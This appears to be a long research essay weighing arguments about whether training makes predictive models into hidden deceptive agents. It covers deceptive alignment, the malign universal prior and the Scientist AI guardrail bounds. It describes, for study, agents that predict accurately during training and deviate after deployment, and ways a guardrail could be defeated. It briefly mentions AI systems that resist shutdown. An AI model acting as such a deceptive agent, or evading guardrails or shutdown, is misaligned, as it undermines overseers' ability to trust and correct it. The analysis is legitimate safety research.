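Even if it were proved that the smallest accurate circuit never contains an agent, slightly larger ones still might. If an agent took 10,000 extra gates in a circuit of a trillion, a circuit only 0.000001% larger than the smallest could contain it. Gradient descent doesn't minimize circuit size, and a standard language model runs all its layers for every token, so training doesn't reward finishing early. Limited computation hurts such a network only on predictions that more computation would improve. Proving that a smaller circuit exists also wouldn't show that small changes to the parameters can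 reach it.

If its assumptions hold, Hubinger's construction shows that the smallest circuit for some task is deceptive, but it doesn't show that predicting text is such a task or that training would find that circuit.

Christiano didn't think his question was very important in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods have a strong simplicity bias. His example was weight sharing, in which a network uses the same parameters in many places. A language model applies the same parameters at every token, so a component with 1,000 gates adds a million gates to the circuit for a 1,000-token text, but the network stores the component's description only once. A method that shares weights can therefore favor a component with a short description even if it takes a lot of computation to run. Christiano still thought the question was worth working on, because it resembles more important problems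 and people have unusually strong intuitions about it.

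## Whether simplicity favors a plain predictor or an agent

Christiano expected almost every realistic learning method to favor short descriptions, even of computations that take a long time to run. An agent might have a shorter description than a plain predictor, because it can predict well in pursuit of whichever goal is shortest to describe.

A Bayesian learner can give each program a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. Under this prior, a program 20 bits longer than its rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight. If the two always predict equally well, more text does not change that ratio.

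An agent with a 20-bit simplicity advantage over a plain predictor would lose it after about 350 deviations that each add 0.04 nats of loss. But an agent that predicts well for instrumental reasons doesn't deviate during training, so it would keep the advantage.

The number of programs matters as well as their length. About a thousand programs of the same length have as much combined weight as one program that is 10 bits shorter. A learner could therefore put most of its weight on agents even if the shortest plain predictor were shorter than any single agent.

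### Any goal will do

Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* divides a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for choosing outputs, and an objective. Every model that performs well needs a good picture of the world, and the procedure can be much the same in all of them, so which model is simpler depends on the objective.

Suppose developers want a system that satisfies human preferences. The system could store those preferences, which are very complicated, or store a pointer to them in its model of the world, which might still take many bits. A deceptive system doesn't need to store either, because it can have the simplest long-term goal available and work out, each time it runs, what its trainers want to see. One objection is that it must still contain a pointer to the training objective, or it couldn't perform well. But it doesn't have to store that pointer if it can find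 the objective through general reasoning.

Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, connects this reasoning to a counting argument. Many goals would give a model an instrumental reason to do well in training, while few would make it do well for the intended reason. Because the first group is so large, it probably contains at least one short goal. Carlsmith says Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code for the algorithm that a network's weights implement. Carlsmith also calls discussions of the topic "often problematically vague," both about which kind of simplicity people mean and about how gradient descent is supposed to select for it.

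The advantage from having many goals to choose from has a ceiling, which is easy to calculate if a model has a separate slot for its goal. Suppose the code for goals never has one complete goal as the beginning of another. The weights of all possible goals then add up to at most one. If the intended goal takes $m$ bits, its weight is $2^{-m}$, and all the other goals together can outweigh it by at most

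$$\frac{1-2^{-m}}{2^{-m}} = 2^m - 1.$$

For a 200-bit intended goal, the ceiling on the agent's advantage is too high to matter much. For a 10-bit goal, the ceiling is 1,023 to one, and any extra machinery the agent needs reduces its advantage further, with ten extra bits being enough to cancel it.

### Prediction is a short goal too

A predictor's intended goal may be very short to describe. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, point out that almost all the difficulty of predicting the next token lies in modeling the world. Once a model can do that, they argue, the instruction to minimize cross-entropy should be "almost trivial to encode." That instruction can be about as short as the shortest long-term goals, so a plain predictor doesn't necessarily need a longer description than an agent. The paper is part of *Conditioning Predictive Models*,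 which calls predictive models the easiest case its authors know of for getting a model to adopt the goal it was trained on.

A predictor also needs an account of how the world produces the data it sees, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls its "camera." For a language model, the camera covers what people post on the internet, what a company collects and filters, and how software splits the result into tokens. Many possible cameras fit all the training data but imply different predictions in unfamiliar cases, such as a future in which no humans are left to curate text. The predictor needs a rule for such cases, and that rule might take many bits to specify.

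An agent could save these bits by choosing the interpretation of its camera that would give it the most power, and working that out only when needed. Hubinger and colleagues worry that this could be one of the shortest ways to specify a camera that looks right during training. But an agent also needs to know how well it is doing on its own goal in any possible state of the world, so it needs a camera aimed at that goal. They conclude that the comparison probably depends on which camera is simpler, and suggest keeping data collection as straightforward as possible so that the predictor's camera is easy to describe.

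This worry seems to require too much of the predictor. Nothing in training requires it to handle a world without humans in any particular way. A network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs can follow from what it learned on familiar ones, without extra bits to specify it. Many of the resulting behaviors would be wrong or useless but wouldn't serve any goal. They all count toward the plain predictor's total weight, just as the many possible goals count toward the agent's.

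The predictor's advantage is less certain after further training. When a user asks a base model for a helpful answer, the prompt describes the helpful character, but a model trained to be helpful has to store that description itself. Hubinger and colleagues think this description could be longer than that of an agent that has a simple goal and works out what its trainers reward. If the helpful character took 200 bits to specify, the ceiling would again be too high to be very reassuring.

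### What to count

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the reasoning behind counting arguments would also show that neural networks can't generalize. Suppose a network has to learn a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs, and it trains on 64 of them. About 18 billion billion functions fit the training data perfectly, and nearly all of them get only around half of the remaining answers right. Someone who counted functions would expect the network to do no better than a coin toss on new inputs. In practice networks often do much better, so what most of the fitting functions do is a poor guide to what training will find.

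Hubinger replied that the count should cover programs or parameter settings, not functions. A simple function such as "always answer yes" has a very short program, and many longer programs compute it too. A function with no pattern needs a program about as long as its full list of answers. Counting programs therefore favors functions that generalize, so the overfitting example doesn't refute Hubinger's version of the argument.

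The reply saves the method, but the easiest argument for the conclusion, that more goals lead to scheming than to honest prediction, is no longer enough. Someone has to show that the programs containing agents have more total weight, and for a predictor this again depends on the lengths of two short goals and two cameras.

Belrose and Pope also rejected the idea that a network has a goal as a separate component that could be swapped for another. If they are right, comparing goal lengths may make no sense, and the ceiling calculated above loses its meaning. The claim that an agent is simpler would also lose its basis, since it depends on replacing a long goal with a short one. Even if networks represent goals separately, a goal that reuses a concept the network already has might add only a few bits. That would narrow the difference between goals, whichever is shorter.

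### Agents in a simple universe

The universal-prior argument gives a different reason to expect agents, which starts from the difficulty of describing where data come from. Solomonoff's predictor uses the universal prior, which covers every program and ignores running time. Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that agents might dominate the prior's predictions whenever people used those predictions for important decisions.

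His example was a camera whose output the predictor has to continue. The obvious explanation of the data is the laws of physics, followed by directions to one camera on one planet. The directions could be long, because nothing in basic physics singles out that camera.

A competing explanation begins with a different universe that has very simple laws. Christiano guessed that machines with two to four internal states could probably produce universes that support life. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few rules. If such a universe runs long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in it, learn its physics, and realize that someone elsewhere might be running their universe as a hypothesis. A program that contains their universe also needs a rule for reading part of it out as data. The beings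 could work out which reading rules are shortest and arrange matter in the places those rules read.

To choose what to write, they could then simulate other civilizations, find people who use the universal prior to make important decisions, and copy the data those people are trying to predict. A program containing the beings would predict those data correctly and gain weight. At a well-chosen moment, the beings would write something false to influence the decision. This is the same strategy as an instrumental predictor's, except that the agent is a civilization inside one of the predictor's hypotheses.

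Christiano thought that such programs could easily have more than a millionth or a billionth of the total weight, which is the weight of a single program 20 to 30 bits long. Some invented numbers show how that could be enough to outweigh the true explanation. Suppose our physics takes 100 bits to describe and the directions to the camera take 300, for a total of 400. The simple universe takes 20 bits and its reading rule takes 10. If one civilization in a thousand tries the scheme, that adds 10 bits, and if the beings divide their effort evenly among a billion data streams, picking out ours adds another 30. The total is 70 bits, so the agents start with $2^{330}$ times the weight of the true explanation.

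### Paying for the same location

Cohen (2021), in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, and later Cohen and Hutter challenge this comparison. They argue that the beings still have to specify the camera, since they must pick our data stream out of all the streams they might copy, and that choice takes bits too.

Cohen and Hutter then question whether the beings are needed. If the beings choose data streams from some distribution over important decisions, a program could sample from that distribution directly. In the example above, such a program might use 30 bits to describe the distribution and another 30 to pick our stream from it. At 60 bits, it would be 10 bits shorter than the explanation with agents, and it would contain no agent waiting to write something false. Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with agents were shorter, we should believe that something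 similar is producing our own observations.

Cohen also doubted that the beings could control what their universe outputs. In his version, the program writes its output to a tape that has no effect on anything inside the universe, so the beings can't learn by observation which events get written, or whether an event appears as a 0 or a 1. One of his examples has 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. He argued that the beings couldn't guess the right possibility, however intelligent they were.

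Christiano answered that the beings don't have to know which reading rule applies. They only have to control places that are more likely than a camera on Earth to be read by a short rule. He suggested that they write the data in the highest-energy events in the universe, in star-sized clumps of matter, or with a quadrillion cameras, and that they do several of these at once. A rule that reads one particular hard drive on a moving planet would be far more complicated. He added that if a rule swaps the beings' 0s and 1s, the whole sequence comes out inverted and fails to match our data, so only rules that read the code as intended influence the prediction.

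This seems a good answer to the claim that the beings can't control anything, but it doesn't answer the point about sampling directly. The two of them eventually gave numerical estimates for that. Cohen estimated the length of each part of the agents' explanation and gave a range for where his estimate might end up after an hour's thought.

| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate (bits) | His range |
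|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not started before they act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess an output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Alternative: sample important data streams directly | 30 | 18–100 |

The agents need 96 bits in total and direct sampling needs 30, so direct sampling is favored by 66 bits, or nearly $10^{20}$ to one. The result would reverse, with the agents ahead by 53 bits, if every part of their explanation were at the bottom of its range and direct sampling were at the top of its own.

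Christiano objected that the bit counts in the first three rows were too high. A program could search many universes for the kind of pattern that agents deliberately create to attract attention. He thought this search was probably simpler than a search for important decisions. Cohen agreed that it would save many bits, and tentatively thought the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

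If the search for patterns is shorter by that amount, it takes 15 to 22 bits. Adding Cohen's 20 bits for the agents' decisions brings their total to between 35 and 42, which leaves direct sampling ahead by 5 to 12 bits. But Christiano thought the search could largely skip the 15 bits for deciding to copy important data, because it would find only agents who were already trying to influence predictions. That would lower the agents' total to between 20 and 27 bits and put them ahead by 3 to 10. The dispute began over hundreds of bits and is now over about ten, and everyone's estimates of those are guesses.

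Christiano remained confident about the bits but was less sure that any advanced civilization would want to do this. Cohen's estimates for the last two decisions imply that about one civilization in a million would, a figure Christiano found surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible."

### A prior that no computer can run

A later post, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raises a different problem. No program can compute the universal prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop. The beings live inside a program, so at best they can simulate people who use a computable approximation, and it isn't clear that influencing the approximation would also influence the universal prior.

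According to the post, even an approximation is a problem if it includes the beings' own universe, because they would have to simulate someone who is simulating them. The simulation would run more slowly than their own world, so by the time it reached the moment when the predictor reads their output, that moment would be in their past. They might avoid this, according to the post, by reasoning about later events without simulating every step, but they would then have to forecast another world's distant future.

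One commenter on the post defended that kind of shortcut by comparing the beings to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and use this to gain influence, without building a copy of the government. Another thought the hypothetical was confused, because the conclusion depends on how anyone gets access to an uncomputable prior and which approximation they use. A third accepted the argument on its own terms but thought it had no bearing on real AI systems.

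This argument seems to have little direct bearing on language models, because a network that runs a fixed number of layers per token can't simulate a universe for billions of years and wait for life to evolve. It could reach a similar result only by reasoning about who might be producing its data. Hubinger and colleagues call this "anthropic capture." A predictor that considers every possible source of its data might decide that the most likely one is a simulation run by an AI that wants to influence it, and then predict what that AI would show it next. They think considering every source might be the simplest way for a model to understand its "camera" (the process that turns the world into its data), because ruling out simulated cameras would take extra bits.

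This kind of capture would not show up in the training loss until the model predicted that the simulators would interfere. But it requires the model to assign substantial probability to an elaborate explanation of its data when the ordinary explanation predicts the data equally well. For internet text, the ordinary explanation is that people wrote it, and the network already needs to represent a great deal about people.

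### Planning better than people do

A simplicity bias could also favor an agent because of the training data. Krueger (2019) notes in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that human decisions often come from planning. A flexible model with a simplicity bias that learns to imitate those decisions should therefore learn something close to the planning process, though probably not an exact copy. People plan only so far ahead and want only so much of most things. The model might learn a planner without those limits, which could be dangerous.

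Cohen and Hutter restate this as the claim that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would." Their main answer is that a predictor has to model its whole dataset. If some human actions look optimal, a model could describe those as optimal and the rest as human. But it would also have to specify when each description applies, which would make it more cumbersome than a single account of how people act.

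Suppose a limit on how far ahead people plan takes 20 bits to describe. A program that omits it is initially about a million times more probable, but a few hundred small prediction errors would erase that advantage. Text contains an enormous number of examples of people stopping early, settling for something adequate, or forgetting what they were doing, and a program without the limit would constantly mispredict them. The advantage could last only if the limit never affected anything in the data.

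Cohen and Hutter go further and deny that any human action looks optimal in the relevant sense. Someone who spends hours choosing the wording of a paper is trying hard, but they aren't seizing control of the world to ensure the paper turns out well. A predictor with enough knowledge to take over the world should be able to distinguish these behaviors. This argument doesn't rule out smaller mistakes, such as planning slightly too far ahead in situations the data rarely cover. Krueger allowed that such errors might be harmless, and was very uncertain how much the whole problem mattered.

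Such a planner would also be part of a simulated character. It would make the model overestimate how effectively the character pursues a goal, but it would not give the network a lasting goal of its own.

### How finely networks prefer simplicity

All these comparisons assume a learner that can distinguish between programs whose lengths differ by only a few bits. Real networks do prefer simple functions in some settings. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied small networks learning yes-or-no functions like those in the overfitting example. The number of possible functions grows exponentially with their complexity, and they found that the networks' preference for simple functions was strong enough to cancel this growth, much as the prior of 2 to the minus length does. The preference was weaker when the random starting weights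 were drawn in a way that made the networks' outputs more chaotic.

These results help explain why networks generalize, but they can't settle which of two goals a language model would have. In such small problems, researchers can estimate a function's complexity by compressing the complete table of its outputs, but nobody can write out that table for a language model. An instrumental predictor and a plain predictor would also agree on nearly every entry anyone could check.

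A network's preference for simplicity also depends on its design. For example, a network that only multiplies its input by a square grid of numbers has almost no preference for functions with short descriptions. Each different grid computes a different function, so a typical function has no description shorter than the grid. Simpler functions exist, but random grids almost never compute them.

Singular learning theory shows how fine the comparison would have to be. For a trillion tokens, its penalty for one ordinary parameter comes to

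$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 10^{12} \approx 13.8 \text{ nats} \approx 20 \text{ bits}.$$

A 20-bit difference between two goals therefore counts about as much as one ordinary parameter in a network with billions of them. Researchers would need to know the coefficients of both models to within a fraction of a parameter and show that gradient descent follows the Bayesian formula that closely.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* acknowledges that people don't understand these biases well, so it considers two scenarios. In the first, training reliably finds the simplest model that performs well. In the second, the result depends heavily on the order in which the network learns things. There, a model first picks up rough goals that work reasonably well, and its understanding of the training objective then improves faster than those goals do. According to *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*,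 a step toward deception at that point produces a large gain in performance, because the model starts using what it knows about the objective.

This second scenario looks less likely for a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues note that it also depends on an objective that is hard to learn. If predicting the next token is an easy goal to learn, the network has little time to build up knowledge before it learns that goal.

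## A 2026 formal argument that an honest predictor stays free of agency

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and fifteen co-authors argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident, because such predictors are so rare. Their argument doesn't start from whether an agent or a plain predictor has the shorter description. The paper concerns a design called Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents. LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded in Montreal, is trying to build it.

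### Facts and things people said

The Scientist AI predictor takes a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the predictor might return 0.05. A language model given the same words would predict the next token instead.

Before training, software sorts the data into facts and communication acts. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven results count as facts. Everything else becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's false claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a true record that the Society's FAQ stated this in 2025.

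The predictor also has to explain these records. Whenever someone asserts X, a second model called the Explainer must propose possible causes, including that X is true and others such as the speaker's motives. The predictor assigns probabilities to these causes, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the causes account for the data. A user can then ask whether X is true or what somebody would say about X. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that the second question gets the same answer a language model would give. The predictor can therefore still simulate characters, but it isn't supposed to do so when asked a factual question.

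The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with a broad prior over causal models of the world and updating on a fixed dataset. The loss $J$ is zero only if the predictor matches the posterior on every query in a fixed family.

### Training that ignores the effects of predictions

A predictor that can influence events might make its own forecasts come true. LawZero's example is a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. Consequence-invariant training removes any reward for this. It requires that the loss, the update rule and the choice of saved version not depend on what happens after anyone uses the predictor's answers. Engineers may add later observations to the data for a future training run, but they can't select a predictor for having made forecasts that led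 to good results.

The predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers when asked. Training therefore includes questions such as "What would happen if the system released the number 0.3?", regardless of what number the predictor would have given. Training does not propagate corrections back through the released number.

Bengio and his co-authors also give a mathematical definition. Let $\sigma$ be any relabeling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for future coin tosses. A predictor $Q$ is consequence-invariant if

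$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

for every such relabeling. They prove that the posterior has this property. Imperfect predictors usually lack it, so they require only that training treat a predictor and its relabeled version alike.

In the paper's illustration, a number moves left or right at random, partly in response to the predictor's forecasts. A consequence-invariant predictor can't steer the number toward 5 from both sides, because swapping left and right would turn this into steering toward −5. It can still steer toward zero, because the swap doesn't move zero. The definition therefore rules out only some kinds of steering, and the paper acknowledges that it is hard to test from a system's behavior whether the system meets the definition.

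### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The safety argument assumes that a guardrail checks the predictor's answers before release. Designers specify a harmful event $H$. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of $H$, $\log\frac{P(H)}{1-P(H)}$, compared with releasing nothing, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. A predictor counts as dangerous if, according to the posterior, its deployment as a whole would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set limit even with the guardrail.

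The argument then runs as follows.

1. Causing serious harm through a guarded predictor requires many errors that fit together, or some very large ones, because the predictor has to keep underestimating the risk.
2. Among randomly initialized networks with about the same loss, at most a tiny fraction $R_{\text{shell}}$ make errors in such a pattern.
3. Training gives no direct signal in favor of the pattern, so at any given level of loss it multiplies the dangerous fraction by at most a modest factor $C_{\text{bad}}$.
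4. At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$.

The proof is short. The bound holds within each narrow range of loss, so it also holds for the average over all ranges. The proof assumes that some finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ works for every range and every step, and that training never reaches predictors that had zero probability at the start. It does not use the need for coordination or the lack of a signal, which are reasons to expect the two numbers to be small. Nobody can calculate either number for a real network.

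An example shows why coordination might be rare. Suppose a predictor underestimates the risk on any given query with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The probability that it does so on all of $k$ chosen queries is $0.01^k$, which is one in a million for three queries. Bengio and his co-authors imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. The predictor guarding it would have to make 10,000 such errors, which has a probability of $10^{-20{,}000}$.

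Bengio used the board game Go to make the same point in his talk. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred moves, random play wins with probability $10^{-200}$. He proposed measuring how agentic a system is by the logarithm of such a probability, and concluded that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small volume in the space of all predictors.

But programs do learn to win at Go, because training on wins and losses leads them to those rare strategies. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training still produces them. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that nothing in training leads toward dangerous predictors.

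### The sharper bound and the limit

An appendix breaks the bound into parts. Within one range of loss, the dangerous fraction at step $t$ is at most

$$\exp\big(K_t + K_0 + \ln N - d\,\Psi\big).$$

Here $d$ is the effective number of independent ways in which predictors with that loss can differ, and $\Psi$ is the rate at which dangerous patterns become rarer as $d$ grows. $N$ is the number of harmful patterns, and $K_0$ allows for an initialization that happens to favor them. $K_t$ measures how well the features training responds to, such as gradient size, happen to identify dangerous predictors. The theorem assumes that training is consequence-invariant, that the dangerous fraction declines exponentially under a neutral baseline, that initialization departs from that baseline by at most a known amount, and that training has no influence within a range except through the features $K_t$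 covers.

Bengio and his co-authors prove the exponential decline for an idealized case in which a predictor's errors point in a uniformly random direction. Suppose a hundred of a million dimensions matter for the harm, and a dangerous predictor must have 1% of its squared error in those hundred. Then at most about $10^{-7{,}860}$ of predictors are dangerous. With only 10,000 dimensions, the average predictor would already have 1% of its squared error in those hundred, and the bound would give no protection.

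They also prove a simpler result that doesn't need $C_{\text{bad}}$. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded deployment becomes as safe as the posterior's would be. This assumes that training converges and that the posterior's guarded deployment is safe enough. The guardrail doesn't guarantee the second assumption, because many individually acceptable answers could be harmful together.

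### A loss penalty or a low prior

Bengio and his co-authors claim that the constraints that make the predictor accurate also work against coordinated deception. They could do this by giving deception a higher loss or by making it unlikely to arise in the first place. LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the first mechanism, in which the objective directly penalizes the miscalibration that harm would require. However, the main theorem compares predictors with about the same loss, so it relies instead on coordination having a low prior probability under random initialization.

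Loss does matter in the simpler result, because only the posterior has zero loss. It could also strengthen the main theorem if $J$ heavily penalized the harmful errors, since predictors that made them would then be rarer among those with low loss. The overall argument therefore includes both penalties, but the paper doesn't quantify the loss penalty.

That penalty could be very small for rare harms. Suppose the probability of harm is one in a million if the guardrail withholds an answer and two in a million if it releases it. A predictor that gives one in a million in both cases misses a log-odds increase of 0.69, which may be enough for the guardrail to release a dangerous answer. If $J$ measures errors by cross-entropy, the mistake adds only about 0.0000004 nats on the query about release. A loss that compared log-odds directly would penalize it much more, and the paper does not specify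 the form of $J$.

The definition of $J$ seems to close the gap that an instrumental predictor relies on, because $J$ covers every query in the family, including those on which a waiting agent would deviate after deployment. But real training can calculate corrections only for the queries it samples, and the agent might not deviate on any of those.

### Errors with a common cause

The figure of $10^{-20{,}000}$ assumes that errors are independent, an assumption Bengio and his co-authors use only as a rough guide to scale. Their theorem doesn't require it. A network uses the same parameters for many queries, so its errors are likely to be correlated, and even a weak correlation raises the probability enormously. Suppose networks differ in how often they underestimate risk, and their error rates follow a beta distribution (a standard distribution for proportions) with a mean of 1% and a standard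 deviation of 3%. The correlation between any two errors is then only about 0.09, but the probability of 10,000 errors rises to about $10^{-35}$.

A single fault could also disable the guardrail without any agent. A network could be accurate except that its predictions don't take into account whether its answer will be released. It would always estimate that release adds no risk, so the guardrail would let everything through, including instructions for making a toxin. Training on enough queries about release should correct this, and the paper requires training to give such queries a minimum weight. But the fault is one systematic mistake, so multiplying 10,000 small probabilities as if the errors were independent greatly understates how likely it is.

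An inner agent would be another common cause of errors. Suppose its goal and its rule for acting took 1,000 bits beyond what the predictor already contained. Under a prior that halves with each bit, the agent's probability would be about $10^{-301}$, roughly the same as for 150 independent errors at 1% each. For any harm that needed more errors than that, such an agent would be a more likely cause than coincidence. If the agent could reuse the predictor's planning and its knowledge of people, and needed only 50 extra bits, its probability would be about $10^{-15}$. The volume argument therefore depends on how short an agent's description can be. The initial probability is still tiny, so a modest $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be reassuring.

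Bengio and his co-authors reply that a hidden optimizer must either show up in the Explainer's reasoning or produce coordinated errors, and that their bound covers such errors whatever causes them. This is true by definition, but it doesn't make the bound small. Training favors planning and models of human behavior when they improve predictions. If networks with these abilities are more likely to contain an agent than random networks with the same loss, $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be very large. Bengio and his co-authors also warn that harmful errors can stop being rare if they lie along directions in which networks vary widely with little effect on the loss.

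The paper suggests comparing networks with equal loss to see whether gradients or other training features predict some stand-in for dangerous behavior. It also suggests searching narrow ranges of loss for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The low-loss ranges that matter most would be especially hard to study, because a randomly initialized network almost never has a low loss.

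### Whether training reaches the posterior

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for realistic data, and the paper assumes that training converges to it, meaning that the share of deployment queries with large errors shrinks toward zero. The remaining errors could still fall on the few queries where they do the most harm. Similarly, the limit on a Bayesian predictor's total lifetime error doesn't determine when the errors occur.

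The posterior could be misleading, as in the argument that beings in a simple universe might take over the universal prior. Bengio and his co-authors reply that auditors would be able to see explanations involving a malicious agent, and that an honest posterior would include the agent's likely harms and so make the guardrail more cautious. This reply works if the posterior gives weight to a malicious agent in the world, but it works less well if the agent belongs to a hypothesis that predicts accurately until it wrongly predicts that something is safe. The paper defines danger by the posterior's probabilities, so a posterior dominated by that hypothesis could classify a harmful predictor as safe. The safety argument therefore also requires a neutral prior and neutral data collection.

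In 2025, an audience member asked Bengio which part of the program might prove hardest. He named the meaning of the unobserved statements, because "X is true" could gradually come to mean something else inside the system. He had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, so he proposed tests for it. In April 2026, two months before the paper appeared, Bengio discussed the program with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Critics at the time doubted that the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory, and thought it might arrive too late to matter. They were objecting to the program as a whole and didn't address the theorem, which came later.

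### Agents built on top, and ordinary language models

The argument covers only hidden goals that arise in the predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, isolated honest mistakes or interactions between several predictors. The paper also reports only a partial solution to the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, since some of its internal knowledge might never appear in words.

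The predictor can still be part of an agent. Software could repeatedly query it for what an agent would do to reach some goal, then carry out the answers. Bengio said in his talk that people would control when this happened, but that the usual problems with agents, such as harmful instrumental goals, would return. LawZero also plans to use the predictor to screen the actions of other AI agents, and that combined system would be agentic even if the predictor wasn't.

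Ordinary language models meet only some of the argument's conditions. The claim about training signals largely applies to a base model, because it learns from finished text. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, accept that a model of human text isn't goal-directed as a predictor, but say that further training or the software around it can easily make it goal-directed. A base model also learns from text that doesn't separate facts from what people said, and imitating goal-directed writers lowers its loss. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* cites AI systems that resist shutdown as an example of what imitating people might produce.

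For this reason, the Scientist AI predictor starts from random parameters rather than a pretrained language model. Assistants are even further from the theorem's conditions than pretrained models, because reinforcement learning rewards them for how their answers affect the people or programs that score them. This reward is the kind of direct signal that the argument excludes, and it could make $C_{\text{bad}}$ large.

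## Experiments on unused parts of trained networks

Cohen and Hutter expect training to dismantle an agent that a constant "yes" could replace, and weight decay should shrink any parts that stay unused. Researchers have tested both ideas on things simpler than an agent, such as memorized answers and behaviors they deliberately trained into a network. Training often removes these, but the time it takes varies enormously, and sometimes it doesn't remove them at all.

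### Memorized sums

The clearest case is the clock arithmetic that Simplicia and Doomimir argued about. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on about 3,800 pairs, 30% of the 12,769 possible, with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. Each training step used all of these pairs.

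The network first memorized the training pairs and got the others wrong. Thousands of steps later it began to get the others right, a delayed jump known as grokking. By then it had learned the trigonometric method, which represents sums as waves of five particular frequencies. The researchers measured how well the network did from memory by removing those five frequencies from its outputs, and how well it did with the trigonometric method by keeping only those frequencies.

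The network memorized its training data until about step 1,400. From then until step 9,400, the trigonometric method grew and the network relied less on memory, while the training loss stayed flat. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, in a phase the paper calls cleanup, the network lost its memorized answers, the total size of the weights dropped sharply, and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

This closely resembles the removal that Cohen and Hutter describe. Two mechanisms gave the right answers on the training data, and training removed the one that needed larger weights. But this happened only under regularization, meaning some pressure on the network besides the prediction loss. Without weight decay, the network kept its memorized answers and apparently never built the other mechanism. Randomly switching off neurons during training could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size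 of the weights couldn't.

Weight decay was also unusually strong here. An idle weight would lose 0.1% of its size at each step, so it would halve about every 690 steps and have only 0.03% of its size left after the 8,000 steps of the middle phase. The memorized answers lasted longer than that because they were still lowering the training loss, so gradient descent kept rebuilding them until the trigonometric method could take over. In the earlier language-model example with a constant learning rate, an idle weight shrinks only as much in 100,000 steps as it does here in 3,000. After 3,000 steps, this network was still far from cleanup.

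*Omnigrok* (2022) predicts that the time a network needs to generalize is inversely proportional to the weight decay. In its experiments, networks with very little decay generalized sooner than predicted, and very strong decay disrupted training. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) also finds collapse at high weight decay, so engineers can't keep speeding up cleanup by raising the decay. The timing also depends on the task. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a network learning a related family of operations from abstract algebra was in the middle phase from step 2,200 to step 87,000.

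Even after training, the network in the addition experiment had remnants in its outputs that raised its loss. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the useful waves from the outputs, the loss fell by 70%, from 0.00000024 nats to 0.00000007. If the remnants raise the loss only on pairs outside the training set, training never corrects them.

### When two mechanisms are evenly matched

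Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why one mechanism inside a trained network replaces another. They call these mechanisms circuits (unrelated to the Boolean circuits in Christiano's question). An efficient circuit produces high scores for the right answers from small weights. The prediction loss pushes those scores up and weight decay pushes the weights down, so if two circuits both give the right answers, training can lower the loss and shrink the weights by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

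The less efficient circuit needn't vanish. In their simplified model, two circuits add $w_1$ and $w_2$ to the score of the right answer, and the loss on the training data depends only on the sum. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the parameter norms (the square root of the sum of squared weights) that each circuit needs to add one point. Multiplying every weight in a network of $\kappa$ layers by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^\kappa$, so the weight penalty is proportional to

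$$P_1^2\,w_1^{2/\kappa} + P_2^2\,w_2^{2/\kappa}.$$

Suppose the second circuit needs twice the norm of the first. If $\kappa$ is 1, the penalty is lowest when the second circuit produces 20% of the output. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, it is lowest when the first circuit produces all of the output.

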